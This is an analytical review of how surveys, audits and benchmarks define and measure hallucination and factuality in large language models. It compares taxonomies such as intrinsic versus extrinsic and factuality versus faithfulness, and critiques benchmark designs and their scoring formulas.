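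A model may get a fact wrong because the fact is absent from its training data. Wang and colleagues (2023) give the example of asking for the chief executive of the insurer Assicurazioni Generali. BloombergGPT, a financial model, correctly names Philippe Donnet, while the general-purpose GPT-NeoX names three other people. Facts also change after training ends. Oasis announced their reunion in August 2024, so a model whose data stopped early that year would describe the band as broken up. The training data may also contain a false version of a fact, which the model then learns.

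A fact in the training data may also fail to reach the weights. The survey reviews experiments on where models store facts. In causal tracing, researchers disrupt the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt) and then restore them piece by piece to see which ones bring the right answer back. This work pointed to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Researchers have described such a layer as a memory:

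output = m₁(x)·v₁ + m₂(x)·v₂ + … + mₙ(x)·vₙ

Here x represents the text so far, mᵢ(x) measures how strongly x matches the i-th stored pattern, and vᵢ is the content that the layer adds when x matches that pattern. Many of the vᵢ correspond to concepts a person can recognise. According to the survey, these experiments deal with single facts, and how models organise and connect facts is still largely unknown.

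Augenstein and colleagues point out that tests of editing a model's weights to correct a fact check a few paraphrases of the changed fact and some unrelated facts, but not the changed fact's consequences. For example, if an edit changes the venue the model gives for Oasis's first gig to a club in Liverpool, the model should also say that the gig took place in Liverpool.

Wrong answers alone do not show whether a model failed to store a fact or failed to recall it. Wang and colleagues (2023) use the label "immemorization" for both, and support it by noting that ChatGPT trained on Wikipedia and still fails questions written from Wikipedia. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a way to separate the two. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the passage, cut off just before the answer, to see whether it could supply the missing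 words. They then asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the order of the source text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). The model answered each item eight times. If g(q) is the share of its gradable answers to q that were correct, then

- the model encodes the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two tasks that include the passage
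- the model knows the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Storage was still the main problem for small models, and the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts.

Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded after one success but as known only after four. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each task would encode 96% of facts but know only 41%. Real results are not independent, so the true effect is smaller. The definitions also cannot explain why GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts on direct questions but 74% on reversed ones, since both types of question had the same standard.

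The reversed questions also cast doubt on both strands' classification of the "reversal curse" as a reasoning failure. Earlier researchers had found that a model could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who her son was. Wang and colleagues (2023) classify this as a reasoning failure, as do Huang and colleagues in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. But Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when models could choose from four options. The models could recognise the answer, so they had the association but had trouble recalling it.

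The surveys' explanation of errors about rare facts needs a similar correction. Both attribute these errors largely to a failure to learn, citing studies in which accuracy rose with the number of relevant training documents, but that correlation fits a failure of recall equally well. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, but it directly recalled 85% of the encoded popular facts and only 63% of the encoded rare ones. When models designed to write out intermediate steps before answering did so, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had not recalled directly. However, even an obscure Wikipedia page is fairly prominent, and models may well not have encoded facts found only in a company manual.

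A model can also recall the wrong fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors with no connection to stored knowledge from errors that draw on real associations with the subject. The answer that named Afonso II's wife as his mother is probably an error of the second kind. Inside the model, errors of the second kind look much like correct recall. Detectors that used a Llama model's internal states scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on these errors, where 0.5 is chance.

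Finally, a model's answer may not reflect facts it could have recalled. Random sampling can select an unlikely word, and an early mistake can commit the model to a false account. When one model was asked whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, it began with "Yes" and then had to give a name, so it named John P. Hale, who had studied elsewhere.

### When the supplied text disagrees

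A model given a document can answer from the document or from its stored knowledge, and the two may conflict. Wang and colleagues (2023) devote a separate part of their survey to this problem. In experiments on models of up to 11 billion parameters (adjustable weights), larger models tended to keep to their stored knowledge when the text contradicted it. In later experiments, ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to follow the contradicting text, provided that it was coherent and convincing. When given evidence on both sides, they favoured the side that matched their stored knowledge. The quality of the evidence may explain part of the difference between the two results, but the models also differed, so the older result is a poor guide to current systems.

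According to the survey, a model should report such conflicts instead of silently choosing a side. That is sensible but easy to get wrong, as the survey's own example shows. One retrieved document says that James Vincent died in August 2023, and another says that a jury convicted James Vincent of murder over a fatal shooting in 2018. The suggested answer adds that, according to the second document, Vincent "was murdered in 2018". That document describes him as the killer, so the answer would itself be unfaithful to its source.

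### What the two strands share

The causes that Wang and colleagues (2023) and Huang and colleagues list overlap a good deal once one arranges them along the chain:

| Where the chain breaks | Wang and colleagues (2023) | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fact absent from the training data | Domain knowledge deficit; outdated information | Recent, specialist or copyrighted knowledge |
| False version in the training data | No category of its own | Imitative falsehood |
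| Fact not stored | Immemorization; forgetting | Long-tail knowledge |
| Fact stored but not recalled | Immemorization; reasoning failure | Reasoning failure |
| Fact recalled but not expressed | Erroneous decoding; snowballing | Imperfect decoding; sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) |

Only the factuality survey has a heading for forgetting, in which further training erases an earlier fact. That survey also gives four causes of errors with retrieved documents, such as distraction by irrelevant text. Its list omits sycophancy, which Wang and colleagues (2024) include.

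All three of the longer discussions name "exposure bias", but they mean different things by it, so a count of the surveys that blame it would combine different claims. Huang and colleagues mean the mismatch between training, where a model continues text written by people, and use, where it continues its own. Wang and colleagues (2023) mean a preference for whatever the training data contained most often, and Augenstein and colleagues mean favouring existing biases over new ones.

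The benchmarks overlap less. Of the fourteen in the main table of the 2023 factuality survey, five also appear in Huang's review of benchmarks: TruthfulQA, HaluEval, RealTimeQA, FreshQA and PopQA. The factuality survey also includes general examinations such as MMLU, which covers 57 tasks from elementary mathematics to law, while Huang's review includes tests of whether a summary is consistent with its source document. Both Wang surveys list HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise hallucinated text, as a factuality benchmark, but Huang and colleagues mark it as not testing factuality.

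The factuality survey also lists eight benchmarks for specialist fields, from medicine to oceanography. This is more than Huang's team offers, but some of the tasks have little to do with facts. One financial benchmark includes predicting stock movements, and a wrong prediction does not contradict an undisputed fact.

Both strands cover largely the same remedies, including cleaner training data, weight editing, retrieval and changes to decoding. They also discuss some of the same papers. Both describe TopicPrefix, for instance, which adds a document's title to each of its sentences during training so that the model can tell whom a pronoun refers to. The factuality survey gives more space to fine-tuning for specialist fields, while Huang's gives more to reducing sycophancy.

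Wang and colleagues (2024) also include a table comparing eight surveys on whether they cover evaluation, improvement and models that handle images. As in other tables of this type, only their own survey covers everything listed. The table marks the surveys by Huang's team and the 2023 factuality survey as not covering images, which is fair, since one treats the subject mainly as a direction for future research and the other deliberately does not emphasise it. It also marks a review of RAG by Gao and colleagues as not covering evaluation, which is unfair because, according to the note in the same row, the review covers evaluation methods. Although the table's title refers to surveys "on the factuality of LLMs", four of the seven competitors are hallucination surveys and only one is a factuality survey.

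### A difference of substance or of label

Factuality errors and hallucinations are separate categories only if hallucination means disagreement with a source, as it does for Ji and colleagues. If false claims about the world also count as hallucinations, "factuality error" and Huang's "factuality hallucination" mostly refer to the same errors. The 2023 and 2024 factuality surveys both use the older, source-based meaning to justify the separation, but most of the literature they review uses the newer one.

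Asking what a model knows is a substantive difference, however, because a developer cannot tell from a count of false answers whether to add training data or to help the model recall what it already has. Work by Calderon and colleagues suggests that for the strongest models, improving recall is now often the better choice, at least for facts on Wikipedia.

Later work has not settled on how hallucination and factuality relate. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) follows Huang's team in treating factuality and faithfulness as separate distinctions within hallucination. The HalluLens benchmark paper argues for separating hallucination from factuality. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, has a label for "factual hallucination" but classes "I don't know" as an error rather than a hallucination, much as the 2023 survey did. It also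 classes a hedged wrong answer as an error, so the same false date can be a hallucination or only an error depending on whether the model sounded sure.

A review posted as a preprint in September 2026 separates the questions most fully. It treats factuality, faithfulness and internal consistency as separate dimensions, and hallucination as an umbrella term whose scope each study must state. Internal consistency adds a distinction the other two miss, because an answer can be true and well supported and still contain an invalid inference.

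## How consistently researchers use the definitions

Competing definitions do little harm if authors make clear which one they mean. In *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (2024), Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues counted how often authors do this. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers from the main language-processing conferences, for "hallucination" and related words such as "fabrication" and "confabulations". They found 164 papers, published up to 19 April 2024, and removed those that only mentioned the subject, which left 103. The largest group, 38 papers, dealt with conversational systems, and another 16 dealt with summarisation.

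Of the 103 papers, 44 (42.7%) define hallucination, but 87 measure it, so at least 43 measure it without defining it. This matters less when the measure implies a definition. If researchers score an image caption by how many of the objects it mentions are missing from the picture, it is fairly clear what they count as a hallucination. Other measures imply much less. The papers that relied on statistical scores used 25 different ones, and a score for word overlap with a reference text can fall because of a good paraphrase as well as a false claim.

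Only 29 papers, or 28%, explicitly follow an established framework. The team counted 31 distinct frameworks, but that number depends heavily on how they counted. They listed attributes that appear in definitions, such as fluency, confidence, extrinsic and non-factual, and treated each combination as a separate framework. If two papers defined hallucination as output the source doesn't support, and one added that the output is fluent, they would count as two frameworks. The 31 therefore include differences in wording as well as real disagreements.

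Even so, researchers who adopt an established definition seem to modify it. If the 31 frameworks all come from the 44 papers with definitions, and those 44 include the 29 papers that use an established definition, the other 15 can account for at most 15 frameworks. At least 16 must then come from the 29.

### What practitioners mean by the word

The same team surveyed people in the field, recruiting them by email, on LinkedIn and Twitter, and at 15 randomly chosen American universities. They received 223 responses, 171 of them complete, though the published percentages fit a total of 162 respondents. About three-quarters of respondents worked in academia, and 69% said their work related directly to language processing. More than 92% saw hallucination as a weakness of language models, and about 12% connected it with creativity.

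Survey respondents defined "hallucination" using 12 different combinations of attributes. Most referred to factuality or faithfulness, and fewer to the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination that dominates summarisation papers. The questionnaire may have influenced these answers. Its question about how often people encountered hallucinations described them as content that is factually incorrect or unrelated to the input, which is close to the definition most respondents gave.

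### Definitions outside computer science

Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched more widely, covering 14 databases, including PubMed and IEEE Xplore, from January 2013 to 1 October 2023. Of the 3,753 records they found, 333 gave a definition, either directly or through a work they cited. More than half of the 333 were about health or academia. The researchers found hardly any definitions outside computer science from before ChatGPT's release.

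The study concludes that no consistent definition exists, and its examples support this. Even within machine translation, one paper describes hallucinated output as fluent but unrelated to the input, and another as fluent but inadequate. A translation that drops a clause is inadequate but still related to the input. The study can't show how many papers lack a definition, because it included only papers that had one.

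### What human evaluations leave out

Definitions should be clearest in studies that ask people to mark hallucinations, because the researchers have to tell the annotators what to look for. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) screened 12,418 papers from leading language-processing conferences and journals, published between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 731 mentioned both hallucination and human evaluation. The team inspected the 150 that used the terms most and kept 61, which described 64 evaluations.

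All but five of the evaluations came with a definition. That is a far better rate than the 43% in the earlier audit, though the selection probably explains much of the gap, since it favoured papers in which hallucination was a central topic. Other details were missing much more often:

| Detail | Evaluations that omitted it, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Checks on the quality of the annotation | 41 |
| Annotators' pay | 37 |
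| The interface annotators used | 34 |
| Annotators' skills or qualifications | 19 |
| Guidelines given to annotators | 18 |
| Number of annotators | 11 |
| Definition of hallucination | 5 |

Some definitions were also of little use. On one scale, a score of 0 meant output with "no stuff that is not factual". In 11 cases, the team could not tell what the annotators had checked the output against, so a reader would not know whether a correct addition to a summary counted as an error.

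Twenty-seven evaluations did not report how much their annotators agreed. Of the 37 that did, only two reported low agreement. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers with poor agreement chose not to report it, which seems likely. If so, the published figures make hallucination look easier to identify than it is.

### Citing a survey and using its categories

Audits of this kind can set an upper limit on a survey's influence. If 29 of 103 papers followed any established framework, no single survey can have supplied the framework for more than 29 of them. The sample ends five months after Huang and colleagues posted *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, which is too soon to judge that survey's influence. Researchers have continued to audit how the term is used, for instance in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026).

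Citation counts are a poor measure of how consistently researchers use a survey's definitions. A paper may cite a survey only to support the remark that hallucination is a serious problem, or may quote its definition and then measure something else. The survey has shaped the research only if its categories affect the work, for example if annotators use them as labels or the paper reports results by type. A practical test is whether the experiment would have to change if the citation were removed.

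### How "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" changed meaning

The definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination have changed, while the citations have stayed much the same. Maynez and colleagues defined the terms by where the content came from, and Ji and colleagues by whether the source contradicts it. A 2021 summarisation paper listed in the appendix to Maleki and colleagues had already used the contradiction test, defining an extrinsic hallucination as neutral with respect to the source. The appendix also lists a 2022 paper that still used the older wording, so both definitions were in use before Ji's survey appeared in a journal.

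Huang and colleagues then replaced "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" with "factuality" and "faithfulness", but Bang and colleagues brought the old terms back with new meanings in HalluLens (2025). They call output extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic when it contradicts the input or lacks support in it. They wanted to judge a model against the information it had been given, not against facts that may have changed since its training.

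HalluLens reverses the label of a familiar example, a summary that correctly added that the London mayoral election was in 2016. The addition was extrinsic for both Maynez's and Ji's teams. In HalluLens it is intrinsic, because the article does not support it, and not extrinsic, because the training data presumably contains the date. But the HalluLens definition is not quite consistent, because it also describes extrinsic content as content that the input can neither support nor refute, and the added date fits that description.

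Cossio uses much of HalluLens's wording but broadens the definitions of both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Intrinsic hallucination includes contradictions within the output, such as a summary that gives someone's birth year as 1980 and later as 1975. The abstract describes extrinsic hallucination as inconsistent with "training data or reality", although HalluLens had redefined the term to keep those two standards apart.

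The definitions change again in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), which presents a ten-item questionnaire on how reliable users find a chatbot. Müller's team writes that surveys distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, "arising from internal inconsistency", from extrinsic ones, which involve unsupported external facts. They credit this distinction to the surveys by Ji's and Zhang's teams. But Ji's team counts self-contradiction as intrinsic only in dialogue, where the system's earlier replies form part of its source, and Zhang's team does not classify hallucinations as intrinsic or extrinsic.

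| Work | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Correct date that the source omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues (2020) | Combines source material wrongly | Adds material absent from the source | Extrinsic |
| Ji and colleagues (2023) | Contradicts the source | Source neither supports nor contradicts it | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues (2023) | Not one of their types | Not one of their types | Faithfulness: context inconsistency |
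| Bang and colleagues (2025) | Contradicts the input or lacks support in it | Inconsistent with the training data | Intrinsic |
| Cossio (2025) | Contradicts the input or itself | Inconsistent with the training data or reality | Unclear |
| Müller and colleagues (2026) | Inconsistent with itself | Unsupported external fact | Probably extrinsic |

Papers at different points in this table count different things as extrinsic hallucinations, so combining their rates would mix different measures. For example, Ji's team would class a summary that consistently gives the same wrong year for the Ebola vaccine as a standard intrinsic hallucination, but it would not be intrinsic under the questionnaire paper's description.

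The two most recent papers also show that citations are an unreliable guide to influence. Cossio illustrates the terms with the Ebola vaccine and the Chinese vaccine trials, which both appear in Ji's survey, but that survey is not among Cossio's 109 references. The questionnaire paper cites Ji's survey, but none of the questionnaire's items depend on it. They cover factual accuracy, sources, logical coherence, deceptive presentation and how well the system responds to correction.

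The audits contain similar mistakes, since a dozen overlapping schemes are hard to summarise correctly even for researchers who study the confusion between them. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues say that Ji's survey bases its definition on missing support in the training data, but the survey's definition refers to the source. Schmidtová and colleagues group Huang's scheme with work on faithfulness to the input, although half of the scheme concerns facts about the world.

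### A survey's account of a benchmark

Mistakes in a survey's summaries matter more when readers rely on the survey instead of reading the papers it covers. Cossio's survey describes HalluLens as a benchmark that sorts hallucinations into factual, ethical, logical, temporal and task-specific types. It also says that each instance is labeled by category, severity and whether it is grounded.

The HalluLens paper describes something quite different. It has two types of hallucination, extrinsic and intrinsic, and explicitly excludes factuality. For extrinsic hallucination, the team created three tasks:

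- short questions based on Wikipedia pages
- longer questions, also from Wikipedia, that need at least a paragraph to answer
- questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented bookstore in Hong Kong

For intrinsic hallucination, they adopted three existing benchmarks. They describe these tasks without an ethical or temporal category or grades of severity. Labelling each instance in advance would also be difficult for the new tasks, because the software generates new questions for each evaluation so that models cannot memorise them.

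The categories that Cossio attributes to HalluLens closely match headings in Cossio's own list of hallucination types. Someone who chose the benchmark based on this mistaken description, perhaps to test a model for defamatory claims, would find it unsuitable.

Cossio also misdescribes FActScore, presenting it as a test of whether a summary follows from its source document. FActScore splits generated text into individual facts and checks each one against a knowledge base, as Müller and colleagues correctly report. Two wrong descriptions in one survey don't show how common such errors are, but both were easy to check against the original papers.

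### arXiv's rule on review articles

Many of the surveys first appeared as preprints on arXiv, where surveys are now harder to post. The notice *Attention Authors* (31 October 2025) requires review articles and position papers in computer science to be peer reviewed and accepted by a journal or conference before they are submitted to arXiv. Moderators previously accepted such papers at their discretion. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology Library quotes the stated reason: arXiv "has been flooded with papers". Generative AI has contributed by making papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new research results.

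If the rule had been in force then, arXiv would not have posted *Siren's Song* until its journal accepted it, 21 months later. People building benchmarks were looking for definitions during those months.

In return, the rule should give readers fewer surveys that nobody has checked. Reviewers might well have noticed the description of HalluLens, since the paper is freely available. But peer review also misses errors. The audit by Narayanan Venkit's team appeared at a peer-reviewed conference with a misattributed definition, and it gives 29 out of 103 as 27% rather than 28%. The rule will probably do more to reduce the number of surveys than to correct the ones that remain.

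### Whether to replace the word

Some researchers think the confusion begins with the word "hallucination" itself. Maleki and colleagues report two objections that Østergaard and colleagues raised in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. The first is that a language model doesn't perceive anything, and its errors come from data and prompts. The second is that naming a machine's faults after a symptom of schizophrenia adds to the stigma of mental illness.

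"Confabulation" avoids the first objection. In medicine it means producing a false memory without intending to deceive, which resembles what a model does when it fills a gap in its knowledge with a plausible invention. One academic in the practitioner survey preferred it to "fabrication" because "fabrication" suggests intent. But it is still a clinical term, so the concern about stigma remains. It also fits some errors badly, such as misreading a date in a document the model has just received, because the model is not filling a gap in its memory.

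"Fabrication" was the most popular alternative in the survey. About 40% of those who did not keep "hallucination" suggested it, or roughly 18% of all respondents. One respondent said that "hallucination" makes an AI system sound human, with human senses. Maleki's team also favours "fact fabrication", which lacks the psychiatric associations. "Fabrication" describes invented court cases and book titles well, but it is less suitable when a model accurately repeats a false claim from its training data, because the model has not made anything up.

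Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024 for the term "bullshit", which they use in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Unlike the other candidate terms, it makes a claim about the cause of the errors, which is that language models are indifferent to truth. But if a model is indifferent to truth, its correct answers are bullshit too, so the term cannot distinguish the answers that need fixing. The indifference is also open to question. Müller and colleagues take the argument seriously but cite evidence that larger models can assess their own answers and are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

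The best argument for keeping "hallucination" is that people already know it. Andrej Karpathy used it in 2015 for a neural network that made up web addresses, and Dictionary.com chose "hallucinate" as its word of the year for 2023. A new term would make it harder to find the older research. Ji and colleagues also defended the analogy, describing a hallucination as "an unreal perception that feels real". On this view, the analogy rests on how convincing the false content seems, so it doesn't require the model to perceive anything. In the practitioner survey, 54% of respondents either preferred the existing word or had no alternative to offer, so the result doesn't show that a majority favoured it.

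A new word would also leave most of the inconsistency in place. Researchers could still disagree, as they do now, about whether a correct date missing from the source counts as a fabrication. Maleki's team already found four cases in which researchers had used an alternative term without defining it. One respondent in the practitioner survey suggested a smaller change, keeping "hallucination" for factual errors and using "inconsistency" when a model departs from its instructions or context.

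## What the categories changed in benchmark design

If the surveys' categories changed how researchers work, the effect should show in benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Anyone who designs a hallucination benchmark has to decide which answers count as hallucinations and which kinds to count together. Four questions help to tell real influence from a passing citation:

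- Did the benchmark come out after the survey?
- Do its designers take their definition from the survey?
- Do its tasks follow the survey's categories?
- Do its scores report those categories separately?

Whether a benchmark scores its categories separately matters most in practice. A developer cannot tell from a single hallucination rate whether the model misread documents or got facts wrong from memory, even if the designers defined the two carefully. Of ten benchmarks from 2021 to 2026, only three take their categories from a survey, and only one of those three scores more than one category.

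### Benchmarks with standards of their own

Lin, Hilton and Evans posted *TruthfulQA* in 2021, five months before Ji and colleagues posted their survey, so the benchmark did not draw on the surveys. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer to which a model assigns high probability because of its training text.

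The first 437 questions in TruthfulQA are those left after discarding the ones GPT-3 consistently got right. Another 380 were then written without being tested on the model. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing literally false about the real world, so "No comment" counts as truthful. The benchmark therefore also scores whether answers are informative. The best model of 2021 was truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. For a human participant, the figures were 94% and 87%.

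The benchmark divides its questions into 38 categories, but these are mostly topics such as health and law. In this case the benchmark influenced the surveys, since Huang and colleagues later used its term "imitative falsehood" as a heading in their list of causes.

OpenAI's SimpleQA came out a year after most of the main surveys. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces its 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each has one answer that should not change over time. Question writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. A second person then answered it independently, and the team dropped it if the two answers differed. After a third person answered a sample of 1,000 questions, the team estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty.

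A grading model marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer stays incorrect even if the model hedges. With c correct, i incorrect and n unattempted responses, the headline score is

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

In the original results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and did not attempt the rest. Their F-scores were close, at 38.4 and 35.0, although GPT-4o gave far more wrong answers. The paper suggests an alternative score that subtracts points for errors. Wei and colleagues mention hallucination in their introduction but cite no hallucination survey, and their grades don't correspond to any survey's types.

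In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions after finding wrong labels, a skewed choice of topics and redundant questions. They describe the new set as a measure of parametric knowledge and also do not use a typology of errors.

Another Google benchmark, FACTS Grounding, tests whether a long answer stays within a document of up to 32,000 tokens. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides factuality into agreement with a given context and agreement with world knowledge, and tests only the former. This division is close to Huang's distinction between faithfulness and factuality, but the paper cites no hallucination survey for it. Each prompt instructs the model to use only the document, so an answer that silently corrects a misprint is wrong, which also settles the problem of the misdated Ebola vaccine.

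Three models judge every answer. Each judge first checks whether the answer addresses the request, since a vague reply could otherwise pass by saying almost nothing. It then marks the answer inaccurate if even one claim lacks support in the prompt. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven sets of instructions on each judge and kept the best. For two of the three judges, those instructions have the judge label every sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support. "Contradictory" and "unsupported" are essentially Ji's intrinsic and extrinsic types, but the final score omits this distinction and records only whether the whole answer passed.

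The judges also make mistakes. On 402 human-labelled responses, the chosen versions accepted between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded ones, so a FACTS score is a rough estimate of how often a model stays within the document. In December, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) updated the judge models and kept the same prompts.

### Surveys in the introduction, categories from elsewhere

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) is a borderline case. It describes hallucination as content that conflicts with the source or cannot be verified. This is close to Ji's intrinsic and extrinsic types, and the paper cites Ji's survey and two other papers in the same sentence. But the error patterns in its examples come from three papers on particular tasks. The question-answering patterns are failures of comprehension, factualness, specificity and inference. The dialogue patterns are three extrinsic ones, and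 the summarisation patterns are factual, non-factual and intrinsic.

The benchmark tests whether models can detect hallucinations, so it needs examples of them. For 30,000 of its 35,000 items, ChatGPT wrote two false versions of a correct answer and then picked the more plausible one. For a question about which highway gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky, the false answer changes U.S. Highway 60 to U.S. Highway 70. The tested model receives either the true or the false version and labels it as containing a hallucination or not.

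Li and colleagues report accuracy by task and count ChatGPT's missed hallucinations by pattern. In summarisation, 3,106 of its 3,868 misses involved the "factual" pattern, which they describe as correct information that conflicts with the context. Some of these may not be recognition failures, since ChatGPT was right to accept the added information if it checked it against world knowledge. These are also counts, so a pattern may account for the most misses because the benchmark contains more examples of it.

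The remaining 5,000 items are ChatGPT's replies to ordinary requests. Human labellers found hallucinations in 977 of them, or 19.5%. That is probably higher than ChatGPT's normal rate at the time, because the team selected requests on which its repeated answers differed most. ChatGPT's accuracy at detecting these hallucinations was 79.44% in the main comparison (another table in the paper gives 86.22%), but a judge that never reported a hallucination would have scored about 80.5%.

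The categories in *RAGTruth* are closer to Ji's. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 responses from six models that had answered questions, summarised news or described businesses from supplied text. Annotators marked the hallucinated words and assigned them one of four types: evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information or subtle baseless information. These amount to Ji's two types, each split by severity, but the paper cites the surveys by Ji's and Zhang's teams only as related work, not as the source of its categories.

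RAGTruth's introduction cites Rawte and colleagues for the usual definition of hallucination, content that is not based on factual or accurate information. Its annotators instead marked anything the supplied text did not support, including statements that might well be true, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards. Niu and colleagues gave these possibly true statements a separate tag, so users of the data can decide whether to count them. This handles true but unsupported statements more usefully than most of the surveys do.

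In RAGTruth, 43.1% of the responses contained a hallucination, and baseless information was much more common than conflict. Researchers who use the data do not always keep these types. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (posted September 2026) describes RAGTruth's word-level labels but computes every score on whole answers.

SHROOM, a competition for hallucination detectors, does not sort hallucinations into types. *SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) cites Ji's survey for the growing interest in hallucination and to explain why researchers disagree about it, but uses its own definition. An output is a hallucination if a reader cannot infer it from a reference text. For example, "My tie is blue" is not a hallucination if the reference says that the tie is the colour of the sky. This definition puts contradictions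 and unsupported additions in the same category.

Five annotators labelled each of 4,000 outputs from systems that translated sentences, paraphrased them or wrote definitions. The annotators were split on 29–32% of items, depending on the part of the dataset. The organisers therefore scored detectors on agreement with the majority and on whether the detectors' confidence tracked the share of annotators who saw a hallucination.

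Disagreement of this size is a problem for any scheme with finer categories, since people who cannot agree on whether a sentence is a hallucination are unlikely to agree on its type. RAGTruth's annotators also agreed less on details, with 91.8% agreement on whole responses but only 78.8% on marked passages.

In *HalluPeer*, a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) cite Ji's survey but reject its categories. They argue that the intrinsic–extrinsic and factual–faithfulness distinctions are too coarse for reviews, where mistakes often involve a paper's numbers or who is credited with a result. They started instead from nine categories in a 2024 paper by Akbar and colleagues, including wrong numbers, wrong entities, hyperbole and reasoning errors. Language models subdivided these categories, and experts decided which overlapping concepts to merge, leaving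 a tree of 265 nodes. Another model then inserted errors of a chosen type into real reviews.

Models tested on HalluPeer have to detect an inserted error, locate it and name its type. The benchmark therefore scores types more directly than the others here, but its designers chose their own categories because the surveys' categories didn't help. The classification task uses only the nine top-level categories. The correct answer is the type that the inserting model was told to produce, though a real mistake may fit several. For example, a reviewer who attributes another paper's accuracy figure to the submission has made an error of both number and attribution.

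### Benchmarks built on a survey category

Two benchmarks build on Zhang's fact-conflicting type. *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets out Zhang's three types but tests only this one. It credits the types to both Zhang and Huang, although Huang's survey uses a different scheme. The software collects facts from Wikipedia and derives new ones with logical rules. If elephants are bigger than horses and horses are bigger than cats, it can generate a question about whether elephants are bigger than cats. The model must give reasons for its answer, and the software compares the structure of the explanation with that of the known answer.

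Six models hallucinated in 24.7% to 59.8% of their responses. Li and colleagues conclude that weak logical reasoning contributed the most. Zhang's scheme puts a failed deduction in the same category as a wrong birthplace because both conflict with a fact, so readers learn little about an error from its category.

*OnionEval* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) also starts from Zhang's types. Models must judge whether simple statements, such as that aliens invented the Segway, are false. The benchmark then puts the same statement into a story about someone reading a book, and puts that story inside another one set in a coffee shop. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, judged 98.49% of the bare statements correctly, but only 0.15% when they were placed in the first story.

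Guessing at random would have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the model cannot simply have forgotten the facts. It must have given the wrong answer almost every time or failed to answer yes or no, which OnionEval also counts as an error. Sun and colleagues found that asking small models to reason step by step helped greatly. They classify the errors as fact-conflicting hallucinations caused by context, but it seems at least as likely that the model failed to follow the question.

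Their summary score has a more basic problem. Let a₀ be accuracy on bare statements, and a₁ and a₂ accuracy in the two stories. The context-influence score adds the error rate on bare statements to the average loss of accuracy in the stories:

CI = (1 − a₀) + [(a₀ − a₁) + (a₀ − a₂)] / 2 = 1 − (a₁ + a₂) / 2.

The term a₀ cancels out, so the score is just the average error rate in the stories and doesn't measure the effect of the context. Two models with the same results in the stories get the same score even if one got almost all the bare facts right and the other got only half.

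HalluLens also takes its categories from a survey, and unlike the other two it has tests for more than one.

| Benchmark | Date, and whether it followed a survey | Definition from a survey? | Tasks follow survey categories? | Scores separate survey categories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2021; before all the main surveys | No | No | No |
| HaluEval | May 2023; after Ji | Close to Ji | Partly, through other papers | No; it counts ChatGPT's misses by its own patterns |
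| RAGTruth | January 2024; after Ji, Zhang and Huang | Cites Rawte, but applies another | Similar to Ji's, with no credit | Frequencies only, by its own four types |
| SHROOM | 2024; after Ji, Zhang and Huang | No | No | No |
| Drowzee | October 2024; after Zhang | Yes, Zhang | Yes, one type | Only one type to score |
| SimpleQA | November 2024; after all but the latest | No | No | No |
| FACTS Grounding | January 2025; after all but the latest | No | Similar to one side of Huang's split | No; the score merges the judges' labels |
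| OnionEval | January 2025; after Zhang | Yes, Zhang | Yes, one type | No; errors of fact and context mix |
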